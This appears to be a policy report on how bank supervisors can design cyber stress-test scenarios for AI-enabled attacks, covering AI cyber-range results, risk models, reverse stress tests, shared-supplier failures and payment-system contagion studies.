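Tests on real software gave similar but less dramatic results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

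### From a success rate to an attack rate

Even on Zero Energy, 12 successes in 12 runs do not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. A model that failed 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra also attacked the same network in every run, so the runs provide little evidence of how results would vary from one company to another.

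An attack rate is a different kind of number. It counts attacks in the world over a period, whereas AISI supplied the target, the model and the instruction to attack. Outside a range, somebody has to want to attack a particular bank, choose to spend money on it and accept the risk of arrest. The usual way to connect these things is to multiply four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

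A range bears mostly on the chance of success. Its cost figures also say something about how many attempts an attacker could afford.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, and that each attack has a 2% chance of success and causes £10 million of harm if it succeeds. The expected harm is £40 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, doubles each group's attempts to ten and doubles the chance of success to 4%, the expected harm rises sixfold to £240 million a year, although no single factor has more than doubled.

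Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the true value of each of those three factors could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, the harm could be from £30 million to £1.92 billion.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate all four factors for nine scenarios. The scenarios differ in the attacker's skill and the type of attack, and include ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. For each scenario, the researchers:

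1. Estimated the risk with little or no use of AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.
2. Split the attack into steps and estimated the chance of success at each, with the help of a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. Estimated how the factors would change if an AI model reached a given score on one of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which are standard sets of security tasks.
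4. Combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for every factor and calculates the harm. The result is a range of outcomes, with some more likely than others.

Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates about AI for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To get more estimates, the researchers also had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values.

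In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the total risk. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. The human experts varied much more in their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, than in their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% and the number of attackers has no such limit. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the humans' but often expected AI to have a smaller effect on quantities. They also expressed less uncertainty, but this does not justify trusting their estimates more.

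Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates also describe the models of 2025, a year before the Zero Energy results. Expected yearly harm is less useful for stress testing because it is an average. A disaster that occurs once in a century adds only a hundredth of its cost to each year's figure, but it may be what a supervisor wants to test. The model's structure is still useful because a designer using it has to specify which factor AI has changed. "AI makes attacks worse" could mean more attackers, more attempts, better attempts or costlier damage, and each would call for a different scenario.

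### More flaws, a steady share exploited

By mid-November 2026, databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

VulnCheck's share of recorded flaws that were exploited held steady at 1.4%, but the number of recorded flaws grew sharply. The share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws among those recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025, and attackers may later exploit more of the 2026 flaws. However, officials said in early November that they had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. Both can be true, because VulnCheck counts flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw that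 criminals use once counts the same as one they use against a thousand hospitals. These figures therefore do not give the number of attacks a bank should expect.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent AI-assisted attacks were new. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models built by four large American companies also got into real systems while undergoing security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means. A central scenario should therefore probably let the attacker in through an old, neglected weakness. A harsher version could reasonably use an unknown flaw in a widely used program.

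The new flaws create work for defenders even if nobody exploits them. Horne noted that major technology suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But repairs can lag far behind discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, though the true share could be higher because some fixes may be missing from the ledger. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the remaining flaws too.

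### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders have AI as well, and a scenario that gives it only to the attacker will exaggerate the danger. Yong calls frontier models a "game changer" for the threat but also sees significant opportunities for defence. In *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), Wendelborn and colleagues at the ECB are more pessimistic and think attackers could have the advantage for now. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) summarises their reasons, which are as much institutional as technical. Cheap AI agents make it easier to launch attacks, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on their use and make decisions more slowly under regulation. Even a bank with strong security could suffer if it has worse access to advanced models or relies on a supplier that fails.

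Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, similarly concluded in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This seems right for a large bank, because a mistaken security change can stop payments, while an attacker whose tool makes a mistake can usually try again.

Attackers may not have to wait long for the best capabilities. The ECB feature notes that Chinese models, which users can often download and modify, matched Mythos on simpler security tests four months after its April release. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's broader estimate that downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

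A scenario designer could also easily misuse the attack statistics in the ECB feature, for example by treating their trend as the growth rate of crime against banks. The data come from a repository of publicly reported incidents that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure, and it excludes many ransomware attacks carried out for money. Its inclusion rules were also broadened in February 2023, which may explain some of the later increase.

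Evidence of what defenders can achieve with AI is encouraging but limited. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of their own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. They controlled the platform and could change it without interrupting any customers. A bank's security team often has to ask other departments, and sometimes a supplier, before it can change a system.

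Finding flaws faster may save little time overall. If a team takes nine hours to find a flaw and 72 to test and install the patch, the whole process takes 81 hours. An AI tool that finds the flaw in one hour reduces the total to 73, a saving of about 10%. If AI also halved the time for testing and installation, the total would fall to 37 hours. A supervisor should ask which of these tasks the bank's AI can speed up, and whether anyone has tested this.

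The simplest way to include defensive AI in a test is to run the same attack several times with different assumptions about it:

- **People approve every action.** The AI finds intruders quickly, but the response is only as fast as the person on duty.
- **The AI can act alone.** It may contain an attack within minutes. It may also mistake normal activity for an attack and disconnect the payment system.
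- **The AI is unavailable.** Its supplier has an outage, or too many clients need it at once.

The last assumption is especially important because many banks may use the same supplier. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić warns that relying on a few outside providers adds to operational risk. If those providers include the main suppliers of defensive AI, one failure could weaken many banks' defences at once.

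### Turning the evidence into assumptions

A scenario needs specific values, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

| Assumption | Most relevant evidence | Reasonable starting point | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation | GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, which measures a whole attack from a given starting point | Test seven days, one day and no warning | Weak |
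| Number of institutions hit | AI-assisted attacks in several sectors; shared suppliers | Several institutions at once, including some that share a supplier | Weak for the exact number |
| Attacker's cost and skill | Median cost of $168 on Zero Energy; downloadable models four to seven months behind | A criminal group with a modest budget | Moderate |
| Patch volume | More than twice as many recorded flaws as in 2025 | Twice as many urgent patches as in 2025, one of which causes an outage | Strong on flaws found, weaker on patches each institution needs |
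| Speed of defence | AISI's two-week search; the ECB's findings on banks' weaknesses; 4% of flaws in Anthropic's ledger marked as fixed | AI finds flaws quickly, but people test and install patches at their usual speed | Moderate |

The 15.4 hours in the first row are counted from when the model was already connected to the simulated network, not from the disclosure of a new flaw. The figure supports the idea that an attack can move quickly, but it doesn't show how long a hospital has to install a patch, and a designer shouldn't use it for that just because it is available. Seven days, one day and no warning are round numbers. A designer should label them as judgement and look for the point at which the institution's patching process stops working.

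The attacker's cost and skill can be derived more carefully. The median run costs $168, so $10,000 would pay for almost 60, and money alone is unlikely to stop an organised criminal group. Getting access to a capable model without safeguards may be harder. The value to estimate is therefore the date by which criminals could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026. "Low" here means the least demanding assumption for the institution.

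| Value | Assumed lag | Date | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 months | Mid-September 2027 | The longest lag that AISI found in 2025 |
| Central | 5.5 months | Around the start of May 2027 | The midpoint of its newer estimate of four to seven months |
| High | 4 months | Mid-March 2027 | The shortest lag in the newer estimate |

These dates could be too early. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether downloadable models will reproduce the most recent jumps in ability, and the ECB feature says that only the most advanced models can pass the harder security tests. A designer who gives these warnings much weight could add an even milder version in which criminals do not get the capability during 2027. The dates could also be too late, because the older GPT-6 Astra also beat Zero Energy and the wait could be counted from an earlier date. Some criminals already avoid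 the wait by buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers, according to the NCSC.

The exact month may not matter much for the Bank of England's next test. If supervisors find weaknesses in 2027, banks will need time to fix them, and the repairs will have to withstand attackers in 2028 or later. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warned that UK critical infrastructure faces AI-powered attacks within two years. All three dates fall within that period, so the scenario could reasonably assume a criminal group with a model at least as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra and no safeguards. The designer can then adjust the test's severity by varying the number of victims, the warning time and the speed of defence.

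## How severe a scenario should be

Supervisors usually want a scenario that is severe but plausible, meaning bad enough to strain an institution and credible enough to be worth preparing for. Recent pressure has been towards severity. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, called on financial firms and their technology suppliers to "prepare for more severe scenarios" in which many firms are disrupted at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Designers can always make a scenario worse by adding another failed backup, but it is harder to know when to stop.

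### Why the standard suits recessions better

Regulators can use past recessions to decide how severe a recession scenario should be. The Bank of England wrote that its 2024 capital test aimed for severe but plausible levels "informed by historical experience and current risks". The Bank's *Detail on the system-wide exploratory scenario hypothetical scenario* shows how this works for a market shock. In that scenario, the yield on ten-year UK government bonds rises by about 45 basis points (0.45 percentage points) on the first day. The Bank compared its assumed moves with the largest one-day changes on record and found that its own were about as large, or in some cases larger. Others can use the same record to check whether 45 basis points is too mild.

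A severe scenario doesn't have to be likely. The Bank of England described its 2025 capital test as a "tail" scenario rather than a forecast, according to FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test*.

The Bank has also applied the phrase to cyberattacks, as MoneyAge's *Banks to be subjected to ‘cyber stress tests’* reports, but the record of past cyberattacks is short and a poor guide to future ones. Attackers adapt to defences, so a bank that secures its payment database may push them towards its backups or its suppliers, whereas raising more capital doesn't cause the next recession to hit a bank somewhere else. Past attacks under-represent the weaknesses that attackers will try next. The tools also change quickly. In July 2026, the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* described AI progress in some areas as "exceeding experts' expectations".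 Most of the attacks in a five-year record come from people who didn't have comparable tools.

Without a usable frequency, a designer can ask whether each step of the scenario could happen and what evidence supports it. This is a weaker test of plausibility, because a chain of possible steps can still be very unlikely, but it can distinguish demonstrated attacks from purely hypothetical ones.

### Making one mild scenario worse

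Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025) list nine "severity amplifiers" that a designer can use to make a scenario more or less severe: duration, timing, scale, stakeholders, nature, news, market, media and poor mitigation.

A hypothetical bank receives 10,000 payments an hour from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and must complete them all by 6 p.m. On a quiet Tuesday, its payment system fails at 9 a.m. and engineers restore it at 11 a.m. Staff process half the normal volume by hand in the meantime, and the restored system can handle 12,500 payments an hour. The bank has a backlog of 10,000 payments at 11 a.m. and clears it by 3 p.m., so no payment is late. The table changes one condition at a time.

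| Amplifier | Change to the scenario | Late payments at 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| None | Base scenario | 0 |
| Duration | The outage lasts five hours | 15,000 |
| Timing | The outage starts at 3 p.m. | 7,500 |
| Market | Turmoil raises payment volumes by 20% all day, but staff still process only 5,000 an hour by hand | 10,500 |
| Poor mitigation | The first repair fails, which adds two hours | 7,500 |
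| Nature | The bank confirms a cyberattack at 9 a.m., and other firms cut their links to it until the next day | 90,000 |
| Scale | Five identical banks fail together and share one repair team, which needs two hours at each | 112,500 across the five |

The change in nature does the most damage to a single bank, even though the engineers still finish at 11 a.m. Cutting the links also stops manual processing, a problem the 2024 test identified. A designer who considered only technical damage would miss this effect.

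Stakeholders, news and media are harder to quantify. Mackinnon and Benjamin note that an incident visible to retail customers adds to the work of communications and coordination staff, that unrelated events can change how people react, and that media coverage can help or hinder the response. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that the bank has lost its customers' savings. Some customers would withdraw money, but the designer has little basis for choosing between 2% and 20% of deposits. The designer could instead ask how large the withdrawals would have to be before the bank ran short of cash.

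Amplifiers can also interact, so testing each one separately would make the bank look safer than it is. In the base scenario, neither a three-hour outage from 9 a.m. nor a two-hour outage from noon leaves any late payments, but a three-hour outage from noon leaves 7,500.

A long outage that starts at a bad time is more likely in an attack than in an accident, because attackers can choose when to start. If one accidental outage in five lasted three hours or more and one in five started at noon or later, only one in 25 would do both, assuming the two were unrelated. An attacker who starts at noon makes the combination about as likely as a long outage alone. Attackers can also wait for market turmoil before they strike.

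The list has no probabilities or upper limit, so it doesn't show when a scenario is too severe. One practical limit is the point at which every institution would fail however well it had prepared, because beyond it the test can't distinguish a good recovery plan from a bad one. In the example, an outage starting at 9 a.m. causes late payments only if it lasts more than three hours, so testing outages of two, four and six hours would be more informative than testing a three-week outage.

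### Working back from a failure

A reverse stress test starts from the failure and works back to the events that could cause it. Take a hypothetical card-payment company with an impact tolerance of 12 hours:

1. **Fix the failure.** The service has been down for 15 hours, three more than the tolerance.
2. **Set out the planned recovery.** Diagnosis takes two hours, rebuilding takes five and checks take one. The total is eight hours, so something must have added seven.
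3. **List possible delays.** If the latest backup is corrupt, engineers need five extra hours to use an older one. If the supplier's specialists are busy with other clients, the company waits six. If nobody can reach the manager who approves a shutdown, it loses two.
4. **Find the combinations that matter.** The bad backup and the missing manager together explain the 15 hours. But the bad backup alone would mean 13 hours and the busy specialists alone 14, so either would break the tolerance.
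5. **Look for causes.** An intruder who had been in the network for a week could have corrupted the backups. An attack on several companies at once could have occupied the specialists.
6. **Fix a weakness and start again.** A protected offline copy might cut the backup delay to one hour. The dependence on the supplier would remain.

The method suits AI-enabled attacks because the company can start without predicting how capable the attacker will be. The tolerance defines the failure, and the company's own recovery plan shows how much delay it can absorb. It makes judgements about attackers only at step five, and can revise them as the evidence changes. The weakness is that staff will find only the causes they can imagine. The result also shows which events would be enough to stop the service, but not which are likely.

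### The European Central Bank's reverse test

The ECB applied this method to geopolitical risk in 2026. Its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes how 110 banks each had to write a scenario that would reduce their CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points. This ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets. A bank with a ratio of 16% would have to explain what could bring it down to 13%.

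Even here, the ECB based the severity on past losses. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, when an EU banking sector lost capital in a given year, the median loss was around 225 to 250 basis points. That period included the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis, so the ECB considered a target of 300 basis points conservative but not excessive. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target.

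The banks' scenarios varied widely, both in the events they described and in the size of the economic shocks. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East, and others described a wider war in Ukraine or tension around Taiwan. If a bank needs an implausibly large shock to lose 300 basis points, its business may be safe, or its model may be too insensitive to shocks. The second explanation would worry the ECB, but the size of the shock alone can't show which is right.

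When the ECB asked banks which operational problems could accompany the scenario, 86 named cyberattacks and 57 ranked them first. But the 300-point target did not include operational risks, and banks didn't have to show how they would restore a stopped service. The exercise is therefore a precedent for the method but provides little evidence about cyber resilience.

The ECB's most useful finding for cyber tests concerns the banks' rescue plans, many of which included the same actions. 59% of banks would suspend or cut dividends and other payouts, and 40% would sell portfolios or other assets. The ECB warned that such actions may work less well if many banks attempt them together. Nearly three-quarters listed technology resilience and cyber recovery, which the ECB classed as largely independent of external conditions. That independence seems doubtful in an attack on many banks at once, since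 they may all need the same specialists.

The ECB also decided that the results would not change its Pillar 2 guidance, the extra capital it expects a bank to hold, although poor risk management could still affect a bank's binding requirements. This gave banks less reason to write a flattering scenario. But the results are hard to compare when each bank writes its own. For cyberattacks, a supervisor could use a reverse test to collect the most worrying routes to failure, then build a common scenario from them for everyone.

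### What Lloyd's $3.5 trillion estimate means

Insurers also write extreme scenarios, partly to estimate how much they might have to pay. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payments system (Lloyd's, 2023). CIR Magazine's *Lloyd’s tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes a highly sophisticated, simultaneous attack on multiple financial organisations. Lloyd's estimated that the attack would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

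That figure assumes that the attack happens. It is a weighted average of three versions, which range from a loss of $2.2 trillion to one of $16 trillion. Lloyd's gave them probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%, or 3.94% in total. Including the much larger chance that no such attack occurs gives a far smaller number:

expected loss = 3.94% × $3.5 trillion ≈ $138 billion

Lloyd's reports $140 billion, which is an average over many possible outcomes, in most of which the loss is zero. The $3.5 trillion figure is the loss if the attack occurs, and neither number is a forecast.

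The probabilities are also unclear. Lloyd's says they cover five years, but describes the 3.32% event as happening once in 30 years, which would make 3.32% the chance in a single year. If 3.32% is the chance over five years, the event would happen about once in 150 years. This ambiguity changes the expected loss by a factor of about five but doesn't change the $3.5 trillion figure.

AI would probably make the probabilities out of date sooner than the loss estimates. If it doubled the chance of each version of the scenario, the expected loss would double, but the headline figure would stay the same. Supervisors can still use the narratives from insurers' scenarios, but they would have to add their own questions about recovery. According to Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, the AI scenarios that the G7 plans to rehearse closely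 resemble the catastrophes insurers have modelled for years.

### When the scenario is older than the threat

CORST26 will take at least 14 months from its launch in April 2026 to its findings, according to the Bank of England's timetable. AI models can change a lot in that time. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that a group convened by the Bank met, also in April, to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model and declared the UK financial industry "prepared" for such developments. By December, newer models had beaten a much harder simulated network than the one Mythos Preview beat that spring.

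CORST26 should age fairly well, because a bank that loses its cloud provider recovers in much the same way whatever caused the failure. The AI scenario planned for 2027 is more likely to become outdated. If it followed the same timetable, the Bank would set its assumptions in spring 2027 and publish its findings in summer 2028. If downloadable models still trailed the leading ones by only a few months, criminals would by then have better tools than anyone had when the Bank wrote the scenario.

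One remedy is to define the assumptions by outcome. An assumption such as "the payment records are corrupt and the latest backup is unusable" will still make sense in 2028, whatever AI model the attacker has. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*, a brief from the Bank for International Settlements, treats a version of this as standard, since stress tests already assume that prevention has failed. However, the test no longer examines whether the attack would have got that far, and executives may not take the test seriously if nobody can explain how the damage happened.

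Capability tiers would restore some of that explanation. In the lowest tier, an attacker might use known flaws against one institution at a time. In the middle tier, the attacker could find new flaws in common software and strike several institutions on the same day. In the highest, the attacker could defeat a technology that whole sectors trust. Institutions would work through all three, and the supervisor would state which tier matched current evidence. If the evidence changed during the test, the supervisor could choose a different tier and keep the institutions' answers. Participants would have more work, and the boundaries between tiers would also need revising.

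Supervisors could also run short variants between full tests. Mackinnon and Benjamin say firms can use variations to explore changed assumptions without repeating the full test. Supervisors already run smaller or more flexible exercises. The ECB runs its thematic tests in the years between the EU-wide ones, according to KPMG. In May 2026 the Bank of England's regulatory arm tested insurers against a massive cyberattack combined with a string of natural catastrophes (Croucher, 2026, *BoE Stress Tests London Market Insurers On Cyber, Climate*). CyberCube's *PRA DyGIST 2026 Response Center* describes that test as a live scenario with changing assumptions and little time to respond.

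A short variant would give up some depth, but that may be acceptable when the threat is changing quickly. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports a call for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers. The best approach is probably to define the main scenario by its outcome, use tiers to record the assumptions about attackers, and run a short variant whenever an important assumption changes, because a fixed annual date could come eleven months too late.

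### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Such an event occurred in December 2026. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and lets computers check who sent a message. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) explains that it protects bank logins and Wi-Fi, and can help secure a city's electrical grid. A flaw in a widely used cryptographic method could therefore affect every critical sector.

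That autumn, many people would have rejected a scenario in which AI found such a flaw, although there had been a hint of it in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. A designer asking whether each step of the scenario could happen would have had some evidence for the first step and none for the rest.

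On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

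Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. They did not publish their methods, so outsiders can't judge how far the weaknesses are from a usable attack. But both companies evidently consider the problem urgent, because they brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

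The announcement makes it easy to justify a scenario in which the supervisor gives institutions 30 days to stop using one common cryptographic method. Each institution must find every system that relies on the method, including its suppliers' systems, and replace it without causing an outage. The designer can choose the method without knowing which one is weak. The exercise would test how easily an institution can switch methods, which *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls the real measure of readiness. A more severe scenario, in which criminals forge banks' messages next week, would go well beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that they can do this.

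The first week of December also offers realistic ways to make a scenario more severe. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that official messages seemed to conflict, cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the threat, all without an outage. A harsher variant could add customers who doubt that their accounts are safe, and then a week in which a bank can't trust the digital signatures on other banks' messages. If all cryptography failed at once, hardly any institution could keep a digital service running, however well it had prepared, so a stress test would measure little.

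## Failures that hit many institutions at once

Few weaknesses are as widespread as a flaw in common cryptography, but any widely shared supplier or program causes a similar problem for a stress test in which each institution responds separately. Institutions can also cause one another to fail even when they share no technology or suppliers. Test designers have to represent each kind of joint failure differently.

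In a common-cause failure, one event hits several institutions directly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and Windows machines crashed at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. A supervisor can simulate this kind of failure by making the same supplier or program unavailable to every participant at once.

In contagion, a failure spreads from one institution to another, as when a bank that can't send payments leaves others short of cash. A test can represent this by stopping one bank and telling the others which payments they will not receive. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* also distinguishes between firms that depend on each other and firms that rely on common technologies.

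In a correlated response, many people or institutions make the same defensive move at the same time. After a 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel distributor, drivers rushed to fill their tanks. Researchers at the Federal Reserve (2022) call this a run on gas stations and say it amplified the effects well beyond the original shock. Each driver had a sensible reason to buy fuel early, just as each bank may have a sensible reason to hold on to its cash or cut its link to a firm under attack. A designer can't write this failure into the opening scenario because it depends on what the participants decide. The supervisor has to collect their planned moves, work out the combined effect and give it back to them as new conditions.

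### Forty banks, each with a 5% chance of an outage

Suppose a sector has forty banks, and each has a 5% chance of a serious outage in any year. If the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same year is:

P(10 or more) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0000207, adding up k = 10 to 40

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k banks fail. The result is about once in 48,000 years.

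Now suppose the banks share a supplier that has a 4% chance of a major failure each year, and each bank has a 50% chance of going down when the supplier fails. The supplier then gives each bank a 2% yearly chance of an outage. To keep each bank's total at 5%, its chance of an outage from other causes must be about 3.06%, because 1 − (0.98 × 0.9694) = 0.05. A supplier failure takes down about twenty banks on average and almost always at least ten, so ten or more banks go down together about once in 25 years.

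| | Independent banks | Banks with a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank's yearly chance of an outage | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of banks with an outage each year | 2 | 2 |
| Ten or more banks with an outage in the same year | Once in 48,000 years | Once in 25 years |

Joint failure is nearly 2,000 times more frequent with the shared supplier. That ratio understates the difference, because ten independent outages in one year would probably fall on different days, whereas the supplier's clients would go down within hours of each other.

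Testing the banks one by one can't reveal any of this. Even if a test measured each bank's chance of an outage exactly, a supervisor would get the same forty results of 5% in both sectors.

Past outages might not help the supervisor much either. The shared supplier has a 66% chance (0.96¹⁰) of going ten years without a major failure. If it does, the supervisor would expect about 12 outages in the sector that relies on it over that period, compared with 20 in the independent sector, so the sector exposed to a joint failure would probably have the better record.

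### A two-day recovery that takes ten days

Sharing a supplier can also slow down the recovery. Suppose all forty banks fail, and each has a plan to recover in two days with help from the same specialist company. The company can serve eight clients at a time:

time until the last bank recovers = 2 days × (40 ÷ 8) = 10 days

Eight of the 40 banks recover on day two, and eight more recover every two days until the last eight recover on day ten. The average recovery time is six days. Each bank's recovery plan was accurate for a bank that failed alone, but only a fifth of the banks recover on schedule.

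To include the queue in a test, the supervisor needs to ask the specialist company how many clients it can serve at once, then give each bank a place in line. The order of the queue matters as much as its length. If six of the forty banks handle most of the sector's urgent payments, the company could start with those six and restore them all by day two. But it may instead start with the clients that pay most for priority, so the order is worth discussing before an attack.

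The CrowdStrike failure shows that recovery can take days even when a supplier quickly withdraws a faulty update. The update made the company's software look for 21 pieces of input data when the program supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft, and staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online. Microsoft put the affected machines at less than 1% of all those running Windows, but they mattered because so many belonged to organisations providing essential services. A supplier's overall market share can therefore be a poor guide to the damage it could do.

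On 20 October 2025, two automated processes interfered with each other in the northern Virginia data centres of Amazon's cloud business, leaving a widely used database service without a working internet address. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but full recovery took more than 14. The system that managed the machines Amazon rents to customers had so many to reconnect that its attempts timed out before they finished, which created more work. The outage also disrupted services in Britain, including those of Lloyds Bank.

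Both events were accidents, so they are good evidence about shared dependencies but not about attackers. In each case, the supplier could identify the fault and start repairs with no attacker in its systems. After an attack, the wait to reconnect would add to the repair time.

### What happens if a large bank cannot pay

Payments are the best-studied route for contagion. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) used 2018 records to simulate an attack on each of the five most active banks in Fedwire, the US central bank's payment system. These five banks send close to half of all Fedwire payments by value.

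The simulation works as follows:

1. The attacked bank can receive payments for a full day but can't send any. Money flows in and stays there, so the researchers compare the bank to a black hole.
2. Every other bank makes the payments that it really made that day.
3. The researchers recalculate how much money each of those banks would have had in its central bank account, its reserves, at the end of the day.
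4. They count a bank as impaired if its reserves fall far enough below their usual level.

On average, an attack on one of the five impaired only 6% of the other institutions, but those institutions held 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. Counting the affected banks would therefore badly understate the problem. However, "impaired" means only that a bank is unusually short of reserves, and it might cover the shortfall by borrowing overnight.

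Eisenbach and colleagues then simulated the other banks reacting by holding back their own payments. This raised the overall impact by about 1%, even though holding back payments can in theory keep cash from getting trapped at the attacked bank. The value of the withheld payments approached daily US GDP. A test of this correlated response should therefore measure withheld payments as well as the number of banks short of cash.

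The researchers also simulated a common-cause failure, in which all of one technology supplier's clients stopped sending payments at once. They identified the clients from regulators' lists for important suppliers. When the supplier had several large and medium-sized clients, the banks that became impaired together held an average of 60% of total assets.

Small banks matter too. Eisenbach and colleagues started from the failure of a very large bank and looked for groups of smaller banks that could cause it. On 9% of days, they found a group of domestic banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, whose joint failure would impair at least one of the largest institutions. When they included small branches of foreign banks, the figure rose to 72%. An attacker would have to find the right group and hit every bank in it, which would be hard unless the banks used the same software. A stress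 test that includes only the largest banks can't cover this possibility.

The same attack would do more damage when financial markets are already under stress. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, repeated the simulation with data from 2020. In late February and early March, when the pandemic disrupted markets, the impact was about 50% greater than in the rest of the year. It began to fall in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve was supplying banks with large amounts of cash. Extending the attack from one day to five had an even larger effect, increasing the other banks' total shortfall from $160 billion to roughly $1.5 trillion.

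### A real attack on a shared supplier

The simulations depend on assumptions about how banks would behave, and few real cases exist to check them against. In one case, an attack on an American technology supplier lasted several days and cut some banks off from their usual route into Fedwire. The Bank of England cites it as an example of financial contagion. Kotidis and Schreft (2023) measured the effects in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, but did not name the supplier or give the date.

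They treated the attack as a natural experiment. For each day, they compared the change in payments from banks that used the supplier ("users") with the change at other banks ("non-users"). If payments from both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the attack. On the first day, which was the worst, users' payments fell by 33% in number and 46% in value relative to non-users' payments.

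Without workarounds, users would have sent nothing. Fedwire offers other ways to pay, but these are slower and more manual, and staff must be authorised in advance. Users switched to them with some difficulty and prioritised larger payments later in the day. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening. The attack disrupted 0.32% of Fedwire payments on the first day, compared with an estimated 0.7% if users had not switched. On the last day, the supplier restored service to many of its clients, which cut the number of disrupted payments by 62%.

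The shortage still spread to non-users, especially those that normally received a larger share of their incoming payments from users. Smaller banks tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve and larger ones from other banks, while the very largest drew on their own reserves. Because these banks also sent payments in the evening, they mostly avoided passing the shortage on again. In the published version, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) add that large banks coped better.

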